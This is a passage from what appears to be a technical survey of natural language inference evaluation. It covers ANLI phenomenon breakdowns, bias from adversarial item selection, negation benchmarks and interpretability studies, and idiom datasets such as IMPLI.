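| Idioms | 45 | ±15 | 0.56 | −7 | −2 |
| Pragmatic | 154 | ±8 | 0.49 | −14 | −14 |
| Exhaustification | 198 | ±7 | 0.51 | −12 | −11 |

RoBERTa scored 53% on negation, against an adjusted expectation of 52%. The other three models remain 2 to 4 points below expectation, which is within the margin. Adjusting for the rounds removes most of the evidence for Williams and colleagues' conclusion that negation needs more complex knowledge. The adjustment could hide a real effect if negation made the later rounds hard, but negation matters in only 10 to 16% of the pairs in those rounds and cannot explain a drop of 19 points. The deficits on the pragmatic tag and exhaustification hardly change after the adjustment.

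The mix of gold labels also differs between groups. In round one, 54% of the pairs that need outside knowledge or judgements of likelihood are neutral, compared with 17% of the numerical pairs. A model that always answered "neutral" would score 54% on the first group and 17% on the second. One third is therefore a poor baseline for a single group, even though the three labels are balanced across the whole set.

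### Selection by a target model

BERT scored zero on the round one pairs because all of them had fooled it. Its average probability for the correct label was 0.09 on that round's counting pairs and 0.07 on its negation pairs. Neither figure measures how well BERT counts or handles negation. A model that got 95 out of every 100 counting hypotheses right would also score zero on a test of only the five it got wrong. The RoBERTa models from rounds two and three scored 18% and 20% on their own rounds, rather than zero, because workers had tried to fool several copies of each model and Williams and colleagues scored only one.

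Other models related to the target may also be at a disadvantage. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies this mainly with AFLite, an algorithm that removes the easy items from an existing test. AFLite trains many weak classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items and discards the items that most of these classifiers get right. The researchers used 18 different models to filter SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of commonsense questions.

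Tests filtered with stronger models were harder for nearly all models. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model. The models' ranking changed with the filter model, and a model did much worse if it shared its pretrained base with the filter. The filtered sets also contained more of the items that annotators disagreed about.

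In smaller experiments on ANLI itself, Phang and colleagues found that its pairs were harder for every model, with signs of an extra penalty for the model that workers had been trying to fool. They cautioned that there are too few datasets of this kind for strong conclusions. The scores from Williams and colleagues fit the pattern. In round one, when workers were trying to fool BERT, RoBERTa-Large tied with BART and XLNet at 74%. In round three, when the target was RoBERTa, it came last of the five models with 46%, and the others scored 50 to 57%. All but about three of the idiom pairs come from the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa, which may explain part of its low idiom score.

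Selection could also make the pairs more or less debatable. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, note that workers looking for pairs on which they disagree with a model will tend to find debatable ones, but other workers then check the pairs, and those they disagree on are removed. They trained one RoBERTa model on ANLI alone and another on SNLI and MultiNLI. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but the ANLI model was much more confident on ambiguous ones. This suggests that the check removes more debatable pairs than the search adds, although the difference in source texts could also explain the result.

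### Other ways to build a breakdown

Researchers have tried several designs that each avoid some of these problems. The GLUE benchmark (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language tasks, includes a diagnostic set of about 1,100 NLI pairs. Experts wrote and tagged the pairs by hand, without using a target model to select them. The tags fall under four headings: word meaning, sentence structure, logic (which includes negation) and knowledge. But the pairs cover more than thirty finer phenomena, so many of these have few examples.

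GLUE scores this set with a correlation coefficient, because the labels are unbalanced. Let *N* be the number of pairs and *C* the number the model labels correctly. For each label *k*, let *t*ₖ be the number of pairs with that gold label and *p*ₖ the number of times the model gives it. The coefficient is:

R₃ = (*N*·*C* − Σ *t*ₖ*p*ₖ) / √((*N*² − Σ *p*ₖ²)(*N*² − Σ *t*ₖ²))

A perfect model scores 1. The sum on the top line subtracts the correct answers expected by chance, given how often the model uses each label, as kappa does. If 54 of 100 pairs are neutral and a model always answers "neutral", its accuracy is 54%, but the top line is 100 × 54 − 54 × 100 = 0, so it gets no credit.

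TaxiNLI (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020) applies tags to about 10,000 pairs from MultiNLI. According to *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance* (2021), the tags fall into three groups, linguistic, logical and knowledge, with negation and quantifiers under logical. MultiNLI's writers were not trying to fool a particular model, so a model's error rate on these pairs estimates how often it fails on pairs of that kind, though the writers' artefacts remain. According to *LoNLI* (2021), however, Joshi and colleagues dropped a category for mathematical reasoning, including counting, because a pilot study found few such pairs in MultiNLI. The original scheme also had no category for implicature. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) added categories for implicature and presupposition, and built its test pairs from templates.

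Template tests solve the problem of having too few examples, since a program can fill in a template thousands of times. The best-known early example is the stress tests of Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), who analysed a model's errors on MultiNLI and built six test sets based on what they found. Two test whether a model can handle antonyms and numerical reasoning. Three add irrelevant material (a statement containing "not", extra shared words or extra length) to see whether it distracts the model, and one adds spelling mistakes. The design affects what a failure means. A low score on the set with added negation shows that the word "not" misleads the model, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to reason about a negation that matters.

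The margin formula overstates the precision of a score based on thousands of template pairs, because it assumes the pairs are independent. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each of several models ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. Scores on SNLI and MultiNLI barely changed, but on the numerical stress test the best and worst runs of a model could be 10 points apart. After allowing for test size, the spread of RoBERTa-Large's scores was 27 times as large on the stress test as on MultiNLI.

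Zhou and colleagues traced most of this to correlation between pairs. If a model answers all the pairs from one template the same way, a small change in training flips them together. When any two of *n* pairs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what the simple formula gives. With 1,000 pairs and a ρ of only 0.01, the variance is 11 times as large, the margin grows from 3 points to 10, and the test is about as informative as 91 independent pairs. They also found that scores on the numerical set correlated poorly with scores on MultiNLI during training, so a developer who picks the version with the best MultiNLI score may get one that is bad with numbers.

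Experts can also write varied pairs with no model involved. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) wrote 1,000 pairs this way with five other researchers for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, loosely following the ANLI tags. They collected 15 labels for each pair and removed the 21 pairs that nine or fewer workers had labelled correctly. People then scored 93.2%, and the best model, a version of ALBERT trained on pairs that the researchers had collected for the same premises, scored 85.8%. These scores fairly measure the gap between people and the model, but only for the ten premises used in the pairs.

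Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for faulty items one by one. They ranked six models by overall performance and had each answer every item 20 times. On a sound item, stronger models should be right at least as often as weaker ones, so the method flags items where weaker models do better by more than chance would explain. Across three different sets of models, it flagged 48 to 58% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, 4 to 8% of the competition problems in MATH, and 4 to 28% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. A flag is a reason to inspect an item and does not prove a fault. Hu and colleagues did not test an NLI dataset, but the method would suit the ANLI tags, where a few bad gold labels could move the score of a 45-pair group by several points.

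### What a sound breakdown reports

Next to each phenomenon's score, a reader needs:

- the number of pairs, the margin of error, and the number of phenomena the researchers compared
- how many of the pairs a second tagger also chose, and the model's score on those alone
- the mix of gold labels, and the scores that a model would get by always giving the commonest label or by seeing only the hypothesis
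- the model's score on other pairs from the same sources and rounds
- which model, if any, helped to select the pairs, and whether the tested model is related to it
- the spread over several training runs or, for a language model, over several prompts and repeated answers

Anyone can calculate much of this for ANLI from the public tags. The small groups are harder to fix. A margin of error of 5 points requires about 384 pairs. Idioms appear in 1.4% of ANLI pairs, so an expert would have to read about 27,000 pairs to find that many. The second expert needed about 35 hours for 300 pairs, so the search would take more than 3,000 hours. Writing new pairs that contain the phenomenon takes far less time.

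## Constructed sentence pairs that test negation

Researchers who write their own sentence pairs can put a negation where they want it and ensure that the label depends on it. In ANLI, negation pairs were about as hard for the encoders as other pairs from the same rounds. The same kinds of model often do far worse on tests built for negation, and some of the failures persist in newer models.

### What negation asks of a reader

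A reader has to find the negation cue, the word or part of a word that marks the negation. Besides "not" and "never", cues include prefixes and suffixes ("impossible", "careless") and verbs such as "deny". Programs do this well. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, trained a RoBERTa model to mark the cues in stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, and it reached an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines precision, the share of marked cues that are real, with recall, the share of real cues that the program marked:

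F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For NLI, researchers calculate F1 for each label and average the results.

The scope of a negation is the part of the meaning it applies to. In "They saw not one but three dolphins", "not" applies only to "one", so they did see dolphins. Linguists call this sub-clausal negation because it covers less than the whole clause. Moving the "not" can change a sentence's meaning. "She didn't promise to help him" leaves open whether she promised not to help him.

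The focus is the part of the scope that the writer most prominently denies. "Cloning does not happen naturally" denies "naturally", so a reader concludes that cloning happens in some other way. Hossain, Holman and colleagues (2022), in *A Question-Answer Driven Approach to Reveal Affirmative Interpretations from Verbal Negations*, had native speakers of English go through 4,472 negated verbs from Wikipedia, news and science textbooks. In 67.1% of cases, the sentence implied that the event had occurred, but with a different time, manner, participant or similar detail.

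Negation also reverses the direction of entailment, as in the earlier example of killing and murdering, and we can use sets to see why. Let P be the set of poodles, D the set of dogs and B the set of things that barked. Every poodle is a dog, so P ∩ B ⊆ D ∩ B. "A poodle barked" means that P ∩ B has at least one member, so D ∩ B has one too, and "a dog barked" follows. "No dog barked" means that D ∩ B is empty, so P ∩ B is also empty, and "no poodle barked" follows. Neither inference holds in reverse, since the only dog that barked may have been a beagle.

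A second negation undoes the reversal, so "It isn't true that no poodle barked" entails "It isn't true that no dog barked". The reversal can also occur without a negation word, as when "every dog barked" entails "every poodle barked". A model that switched its answer whenever "not" appeared would therefore get many pairs right but fail on others.

### Why a model might get negation wrong

Pretraining may be part of the cause. A network that learns about words from their neighbours gets little help with negation, because "the door is open" and "the door is not open" appear in similar contexts. *Developmental Negation Processing in Transformer Language Models* (Laverghetta and Licato, 2022) takes this argument from Kruszewski and colleagues (2016). If this argument is right, a pretrained model should treat a sentence and its negation alike. Researchers have tested this with pairs of incomplete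 sentences such as "A bird can ___" and "A bird cannot ___". Ettinger (2020) ran one such test and concluded that BERT could not complete the negated sentences properly.

Fine-tuning data can also teach a model to answer "contradiction" whenever a word like "not" or "never" appears, whatever the word's role in the sentence. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that such words are a strong sign of contradiction in SNLI and MultiNLI, one of the annotation artefacts described earlier. Attaching irrelevant negations to a pair exposes this habit. According to *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020), when Wallace and colleagues did this to SNLI pairs in 2019, accuracy fell almost to zero on pairs whose gold label was entailment or neutral.

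A model may also learn little about negation from these datasets, because the label often doesn't depend on it. Hossain and Kovatchev's group read 100 pairs containing a negation from each of SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE, a collection from the older entailment competitions. They called a negation unimportant if deleting it left the label unchanged. For example, one SNLI premise describes a man performing with a baton "with no shirt on", and the hypothesis that he is doing things with a baton follows whether or not he is wearing a shirt. Of these negations, 48% were unimportant in SNLI, 52% in MultiNLI and 76% in RTE. Among neutral pairs, the share was 93% in SNLI and 83% in MultiNLI.

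The scarcity of negation adds to the problem in SNLI, where only 1.2% of sentences contain a negation, compared with 9% in Wikipedia and 23 to 30% in reviews, conversations and books. Scarcity can't explain the failures on MultiNLI, where the figure is 22.6%. If models fail because the negations in these datasets are irrelevant to the label, they should do well on those negations and badly on new ones that decide the label.

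### Negating the main verb

To test this, Hossain and colleagues randomly chose 500 sentence pairs from each of the three datasets and negated the main verb of each sentence by hand. Combining the original and negated sentences gave three new pairs for each original pair, or 4,500 in all, which they also labelled by hand. Two of their examples show that the original label doesn't determine the new ones.

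| What carries "not" | Premise: "Two people are working on computers". Hypothesis: "Two people are near the computers" | Premise: "The lot upon which it is built had been vacant". Hypothesis: "The lot had been vacant" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | entailment | entailment |
| Premise only | neutral | contradiction |
| Hypothesis only | contradiction | contradiction |
| Both | neutral | entailment |

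The two sentences in the vacant lot pair have the same content, so two negations cancel out. People working on computers are near them, but people not working on computers could be anywhere, so two of the labels are neutral.

In *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), Truong, Cohn and colleagues later tested a MultiNLI-trained RoBERTa model on these pairs. The model's F1 was 0.86 on MultiNLI pairs that already contained a negation and 0.68 on the pairs made by adding a negation to MultiNLI pairs. It scored highest on contradiction in both sets, which is consistent with the tendency to predict contradiction when a sentence contains "not".

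Hossain and Kovatchev's group also fine-tuned models on the new pairs. The problem persisted on the MultiNLI part, and they suggested that transformers may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation in such varied text. The experiment is too small to support that conclusion, since the MultiNLI part has only 1,500 pairs for training and testing combined.

Hossain and colleagues studied the same question in 2022 using existing data. They sorted the negations in the validation data of several other language tasks into important and unimportant, and compared RoBERTa's scores on each. The task closest to NLI is QNLI, in which a model decides whether a passage answers a question. RoBERTa scored 0.93 on QNLI items without negation and 0.91 on items with it. The difference is small because 97.7% of the negations were unimportant. RoBERTa scored 0.92 on items with unimportant negations and 0.67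 on items with important ones.

That leaves about 20 important items out of 852, so the 0.67 could easily be off by 20 points. The results are more reliable for CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and SST-2 (whether a film review is favourable), which each have about 100 important negations. In CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa scored 0.47 on the important negations and 0.62 on the others. In SST-2, it scored 0.86 on the important ones and 0.95 on the others.

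In relative terms, RoBERTa lost 24% on CommonsenseQA, where 45% of negations are unimportant, and 21% on a set of paraphrased questions, where 97% are. If irrelevant negations in the training data were the whole cause, the drop should have been larger on the paraphrased questions. Hossain and colleagues took the result as a hint that better data might not be enough.

### Negation that covers part of a sentence

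Adding "not" to a main verb nearly always negates the whole clause. Truong and colleagues built a test, NaN-NLI, around negations that apply to only part of a clause. They took premises from the negation chapter of *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* and wrote about five hypotheses for each, changing as few words as possible. Two of them labelled all 258 pairs, reaching a kappa of 0.86 before they settled their disagreements.

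The RoBERTa model from the comparison above scored 0.58 on this set, and only 0.21 on its neutral pairs. On the "not" pairs it had answered "contradiction" too often, but here it mostly answered "entailment" too often, probably because the two sentences share nearly all their words, and word overlap is another known shortcut in MultiNLI. After further training on the negated MultiNLI pairs, the score rose to 0.63, but the model still got every hypothesis right for only 14 of the 48 premises.

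The improved model made no errors when "not" marked a contrast ("not on Friday but on Saturday"), but it got 56% of pairs wrong when "not" was attached to a quantifier, as in "not all" or "not one". From the premise "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake", it correctly accepted "More than two of them made the mistake" but also accepted "More than three of them", which the premise rules out. Just over half of the pairs combine negation with a quantity, and the model scored 0.49 on those.

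Some of these labels are disputable. The gold label for "Not two years ago this company was ranked in the top ten" and "One year ago this company was ranked in the top ten" is contradiction. The model answered neutral, which seems defensible, since a company ranked in the top ten less than two years ago may also have been ranked there one year ago.

Hossain and colleagues tested focus by pairing each negated sentence with the affirmative reading that annotators had given it. For example, they paired "A dormant volcano no longer shows signs of activity" with "A dormant volcano showed signs of activity in the past". A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.89 on MultiNLI's entailment and neutral pairs, but 0.48 on these.

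The second figure is hard to interpret. The researchers labelled a pair "entailment" if the annotator was extremely confident in the reading (85.5% of pairs) and "neutral" otherwise. A reading that the annotator thought "very likely correct" therefore became neutral, although it would count as an entailment under the old "most likely true" definition. Because the score is averaged across the two labels, a program that always answered "entailment" would get only about 0.46. The low score shows at least that the model didn't separate the two groups, but the groups were defined by the annotator's degree of confidence.

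### Reversed and nested negation

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduces MoNLI, a dataset of examples like the poodle inference that tests how word meaning and negation combine. Models trained on general NLI data failed systematically on the examples with negation. Fine-tuning on MoNLI fixed this, so a BERT model can learn that negation reverses the direction of entailment.

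A high score after fine-tuning might still come from a new shortcut, so Geiger and colleagues also looked inside the best BERT model. A simple procedure can produce the reversal by determining which of the two words is more general, checking whether a negation applies, and reversing the answer if it does. If BERT follows this procedure, some part of its internal state should hold the relation between the two words. To test this, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from a run on one pair into a run on another and checked whether the label changed as the procedure predicts. For instance, replacing the relation "more specific" with "more general" under a negation should change the answer from neutral to entailment. They concluded that the model at least partially implements the procedure.

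*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) made the problem harder with sets of six related examples containing up to two negations, of which none, one or both affect the label. To illustrate with simpler sentences, "The man who isn't smiling owns a poodle" entails that he owns a dog, and its "not" is irrelevant. "The man doesn't own a dog" entails that he doesn't own a poodle, because its "not" reverses the direction of entailment. A model that treats every "not" the same way can't get both right.

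RoBERTa and a similar encoder, DeBERTa, solved this test after training on many examples. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows written instructions, failed with most of the prompts the researchers tried, including ones that asked it to reason step by step. But it succeeded when they put the same reasoning into short stories for it to complete. So much of its difficulty came from the NLI format, and its low score on the pairs was poor evidence that it couldn't handle negation.

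### Sentences built from word relations

*This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can judge sentences as true or false without a premise. It contains 381,300 sentences generated from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. Replacing a word with a random one turns a true statement into a false one, so each relation gives four kinds of sentence, with or without negation and with or without the random word. The table shows the accuracy of three models with up to 65 billion parameters that were not trained on the task.

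| Example | Correct answer | LLaMA-65B | Flan-T5-xxl | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds | true | 96% | 86% | 83% |
| Bills are never part of birds | false | 3% | 96% | 85% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies | false | 1% | 95% | 78% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies | true | 99% | 6% | 3% |

LLaMA, which had only been pretrained, labeled nearly every sentence true. Flan-T5 and Vicuna, which were trained further on instructions or conversations, did well on affirmative sentences but labeled nearly every negated sentence false. A test using only sentences like those in the second row would therefore make Flan-T5 seem to handle negation almost perfectly. Flan-T5 and Vicuna also did badly on the true negated sentences in a separate antonym set.

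The sentences are strange. Two native speakers judged only 20% and 46% of a sample to be plausible English, but they still agreed with the intended answer about 90% of the time. The models also did well on equally strange affirmative sentences.

García-Ferrero and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna on about 268,000 of the sentences. It reached 96% on new word relations, better than the two people. It might have done this by learning the sentence patterns, so they withheld some kinds of sentence from the training data. When trained only on affirmative sentences, Vicuna got about 6% of negated sentences right, because it answered as if the negation weren't there. When trained only on negated sentences, it got 4.5% of the affirmative ones right.

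Transfer between types of negation worked much better in one direction. A version trained on affirmative sentences and whole-clause negations ("Kissing is not commonly done by engineers") scored 35% on sub-clausal negations such as "Bricks are made of clay in no context". A version trained on affirmative sentences and sub-clausal negations scored 95% on both types. Training on one of the 11 sentence patterns never carried over to all the others, and transfer failed most clearly for the antonym sentences, whose answers are reversed.

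Laverghetta and Licato found something similar in ordinary NLI pairs. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and two smaller models on about 730,000 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs without any negation, so that the models' handling of negation would come from pretraining. They then tested the models on seven kinds of negation that developmental psychologists distinguish, such as inability ("I could not pick out...") and rejection ("I didn't want to..."). Further training on one kind helped with that kind but usually did little for the other six. The exception was BabyBERTa, a small model pretrained on speech to children. In most cases, training it on one kind also improved its performance on another.

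Training on relevant negations therefore improves scores on similar test items, as the irrelevance explanation predicts. The poor transfer suggests that the models often learned something narrower than the meaning of "not".

### How current models answer a negated question

The largest recent study is *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026), which uses open questions without premises or labels. The researchers took questions from six existing tests, which cover factual knowledge, reasoning over supplied documents and questions about images, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?", to which any other city is a good answer. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, screened the results and rejected 17%, mostly because "never" had added a meaning about time,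 leaving 105,048 pairs of questions.

Each model answered the original and negated versions separately. If its answer to the original was correct, Yoon and colleagues checked whether its answer to the negated version was different and, if so, whether the new answer was at least the right type, such as a city.

| Model | Original question correct | Changed its answer under negation | New answer of the right type |
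|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39% | 29% | 87% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 33% | 39% | 94% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32% | 46% | 93% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 42% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 48% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 53% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 60% | 95% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 45% | 63% | 98% |

The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of cases. The commercial models did not stand out. Llama and OLMo were run only on the four text tests, where GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 42%, below the much smaller OLMo.

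GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, including its own, but three of the researchers checked 240 of its judgements of Gemma 3-12B's answers and agreed with 96% of them. A bigger worry is that people seldom ask what is *not* the capital of India, so a model might take the "not" for a typing error and answer as if it weren't there. Yoon and colleagues didn't test people on the questions, so it's unclear how often a person would do the same. They also don't say whether the commercial models reasoned before answering.

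Two patterns suggest that the typing-error reading is not a full explanation. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, though the strength of this link varied between models. They also had favourite answers to negated questions. If Gemma 3-12B often answered "Paris" to negated questions about capitals, it was worse at avoiding "Paris" when the question was about France. It changed its answer in 53% of cases where the original answer was not its favourite, and in 34% where it was. The same gap appeared in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and test.

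To see how this happens, the researchers copied parts of the internal state between runs on the original and negated questions, mainly in Gemma 3-12B, much as Geiger and colleagues had done. In early layers, the effect of "not" reaches the words that give the type of answer, such as "the capital of". In the middle layers, it passes from those words to the end of the question, where the model forms its answer, and very little passes there directly from "not".

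At that last position, negation shifts the model's internal numbers in nearly the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting this average shift brought the original answer back in up to 49% of cases. The shift is therefore a general signal that a negation is present, and it doesn't contain the replacement answer. Later parts of the network respond to it in three ways:

- some attention heads, the components that carry information between words, retrieve less of the original answer
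- other heads draw more on the words that give the answer's type
- a small set of neurons favours particular replacements, largely the same ones whatever the original answer was

This explains the favourite answers. The network makes the original answer less likely and a stock alternative more likely, whether or not the two differ. When the model repeated its original answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. One head's attention to the words that identify the answer fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases and from 38% to 17% in failures. Doubling the neurons' changes overturned 41% of a set of repeated answers.

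Yoon and colleagues contrast this with people, who are thought to use the original answer to work out what to exclude. They argue that the model fails when it supports the original answer too strongly for the suppression to overcome. Their results only partly support this account. In all four models they analysed, the relevant heads gave the original answer no more support in failures than in successes, and in the smallest model they gave it less. The general signal was also much clearer in the two Gemma models. At the layer they compared, subtracting it had a modest effect in Qwen3.5-9B and none in Llama. The finding that strengthening the network's response reduces repetition is better supported, since it held in all four models. A training method that does this raised Gemma 3-12B's rate of changed answers from 47% to 85% on the five tests it had not trained on.

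### Which failures remain

A test from November 2026 is much closer to NLI and gives a much better picture. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models one or three assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, and "John visited PlaceB" is undetermined. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

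Of seven open models of similar size, only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85% on every part. The other four scored below 60% when the assumption and the claim described different events. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect with one assumption and scored 99% with three. Adding or removing a "not" in an irrelevant assumption left its answer unchanged 99% of the time. In 2023, Flan-T5 and Vicuna still answered "false" to nearly anything negated, so the best small models no longer show the crudest form of this bias, at least on short, regular sentences.

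Interventions on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini suggest that both models track whether the two sentences describe the same event separately from whether only one of them is negated. When Doan and colleagues swapped in the part of Qwen3-8B's internal state that indicates whether the claim is negated, the answer changed as predicted in at least 88% of cases on each check. When they did the same for the assumption, it changed as predicted in 70% of cases. The parts they found also worked on some MultiNLI pairs.

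Gemma 3-12B appears in both 2026 studies. It did well at labelling sentence pairs, but when a question was negated, it repeated its answer about half the time. InstructGPT showed the opposite pattern in 2023, completing stories correctly but failing on labelled pairs. Performance in one format doesn't reliably predict performance in the other, and only the labelling format tests NLI directly.

Neither study covers the harder kinds of negation. Doan and colleagues used proper names and required the events to match exactly, so their test has no quantifiers and no inferences such as dogs to poodles. The failures on MoNLI and on NaN-NLI's "not one" and "not all" were found in encoders from 2020 to 2022, and Qwen3-8B's success is little evidence of whether newer models share them.

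Negation still seems to reduce accuracy when a problem is difficult in other ways. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested logical arguments, some with conclusions that contradict common knowledge. Models were right 84% of the time on argument forms without negation and 73% of the time on forms with it, and negation increased the interference from common knowledge. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026) describes an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed forbidden actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one.

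There is little evidence on how reasoning models handle negation. *SciTrek* (2025) includes 132 questions that involve negation, all about collections of long scientific articles. None of 13 models answered more than 19% of these exactly right. But in their written steps, three reasoning models usually set out a correct plan and then miscounted an article's references. Their errors came mostly from counting, so the score doesn't measure how well they handle negation.

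Even a model without these faults has to know which "not" a writer means. If a patient's file doesn't mention an allergy, one set of rules may allow a doctor to conclude that there is none. Under a more cautious set, the doctor can conclude this only if it holds in every situation compatible with the file. *Not What You Meant* (2026) builds problems on which such rules give different answers, and compares models with and without the intended meaning stated in the prompt. The ANLI pair about the suspected Mafia boss Bernardo Provenzano has the same ambiguity.

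## Idioms tested against their literal readings

With many idioms, a reader must also work out which meaning the writer intends. "In the docks" can mean "under scrutiny" or describe where a marina is. ANLI gives little evidence on how models make this choice, because only 1.4% of its pairs have the idiom tag and the two experts mostly tagged different pairs. Other researchers have built thousands of pairs around idioms.

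### Why idioms are hard

Combining the meanings of the words gives the right meaning for "kicked the ball" but not for "kicked the bucket" when it means "died". Some idioms are easier to break down. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "the beans" to the information, so "the beans that were spilled by Martha" keeps its figurative meaning. No part of "kick the bucket" corresponds to any part of the meaning "die", so "the bucket that was kicked by John" has only a literal reading.

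Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi cite an estimate of 25,000 fixed expressions in English, but a model sees few examples of most of them. MAGPIE, a large collection of sentences from British texts, covers 1,755 idioms. *IEKG* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that 81% of these have fewer than 50 figurative sentences each. Some of the sentences, such as "The thing was on the blink again", give few clues to the idiom's meaning.

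Word overlap can mislead an NLI model into missing an entailment or predicting a false one. Williams and colleagues illustrate their idiom tag with a team that was losing but managed to win, which entails that the team "rose to the occasion", although the idiom shares no content words with "managed to win". "The old girl finally kicked the bucket" doesn't entail "The girl kicked the bucket on the right", although the two sentences share most of their words.

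### An ANLI pair with a doubtful label

One ANLI premise comes from a story in which a man searches for "his dear money" and finds nothing, because it has all been spent. The hypothesis is "The money got up and walked away", which has the gold label neutral, but the model answered contradiction.

Taken literally, the hypothesis is impossible, so contradiction is a reasonable answer. The expert also tagged the pair as describing an unlikely event, which fits the literal reading best. If the phrase means only that the money disappeared, the answer could be entailment. If it means that somebody took the money unnoticed, the answer is neutral, because the premise doesn't establish whether anyone stole it.

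A model could therefore know the idiom and still miss the gold label. The pair is weak evidence about idioms because much of the difficulty is deciding what the label should be. The ANLI pair about the assassinated journalist is a better test, because anyone who knows that "laid waste to" can mean "destroyed" will see why the label is entailment.

### IMPLI

Stowe, Utama and Gurevych (2022) built the sentence pairs in *IMPLI* so that the idiom usually decides the answer. They took sentences from three collections that mark whether each phrase is figurative or literal. Two linguistics graduate students corrected dictionary definitions for 697 idioms so that each definition could replace its idiom in a sentence, and a program made the replacements. The students also wrote some pairs by hand.

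The dataset merges neutral and contradiction into one label, "not entailed". The table shows the idiom pairs and the accuracy of a RoBERTa-Large model trained on MultiNLI, averaged over five training runs.

| How the hypothesis was made | Example | Correct answer | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct definition replaces a figurative idiom | "I've been knocked out cold" / "I've been knocked unconscious" | entailed | 16,652 | 87% |
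| Literal rewriting by hand | "It breaks my heart that…" / "It overwhelms me that…" | entailed | 532 | 89% |
| Definition with key words reversed | "Alison makes the grade for Scotland" / "Alison fails for Scotland" | not entailed | 375 | 78% |
| Correct definition replaces a literal phrase | "There's a marina down in the docks" / "There's a marina down under scrutiny" | not entailed | 886 | 54% |
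| Invented wrong definition | "After taking a bow, the cast…" / "After apologizing, the cast…" | not entailed | 6,116 | 42% |
| Unentailed sentence written by hand | "The old girl finally kicked the bucket" / "The girl kicked the bucket on the right" | not entailed | 254 | 35% |

The model's overall accuracy on the hand-made pairs (the second, third and last rows) is 73%, which obscures the 35% score. Only about 90% of a sample of the automatic pairs had the intended relation, so 87% on the first row is close to the best possible score.

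High scores on the entailed pairs don't show that the model knows the idioms, because a model that answered "entailment" whenever two sentences shared most of their words would get nearly all of them right. Stowe and colleagues found that errors on the unentailed pairs were concentrated where the sentences were almost identical. But word overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored 84% on 282 unentailed pairs that they wrote from metaphors, again keeping most of the wording.

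The errors have different causes in different rows. A model that had not learned the figurative sense of "in the docks" should easily reject the marina pair, since docks have nothing to do with scrutiny. Errors on that pair must therefore come from the shared words or from applying the idiom's meaning where it doesn't belong. There is some evidence for the second cause. The smaller RoBERTa model did slightly worse on literal uses of idioms that rarely change form (the correlation was only 0.19), perhaps because it had memorised a single meaning for them.

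The invented definitions test whether a model knows what the idiom means. The last row includes some pairs that require this knowledge and some that don't. A reader needs to know the idiom to reject the bucket on the right, but not to see that "Now Paul will think twice" doesn't entail "Now Paul will score twice". The last row's score, the lowest in the table, therefore doesn't measure only idiom knowledge.

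Stowe and colleagues added idiom pairs to the training data and tested on held-out idioms. The gains were small, and accuracy on the unentailed pairs never got much above one half. Zeng and colleagues had more success by teaching meanings directly. Three students wrote 56,315 short statements about 1,229 idioms, covering topics such as a person's intentions and the effects of an action. The researchers trained a BART model to fill in missing parts of these statements, along with the idioms' definitions. They also trained it on MultiNLI and some of IMPLI's automatic pairs.

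The statements raised accuracy on IMPLI's hand-written unentailed pairs from 35% to 68%. On the whole hand-written set, the model scored 85% on idioms that the statements covered and 82% on those they didn't. So most of the benefit carried over to other idioms, though some of these may have appeared in the IMPLI training pairs. Training order also mattered, since the model scored only 33% on the unentailed pairs when it learned the statements before MultiNLI. This suggests that training on MultiNLI can undo what a model has learned about idioms.

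### FLUTE

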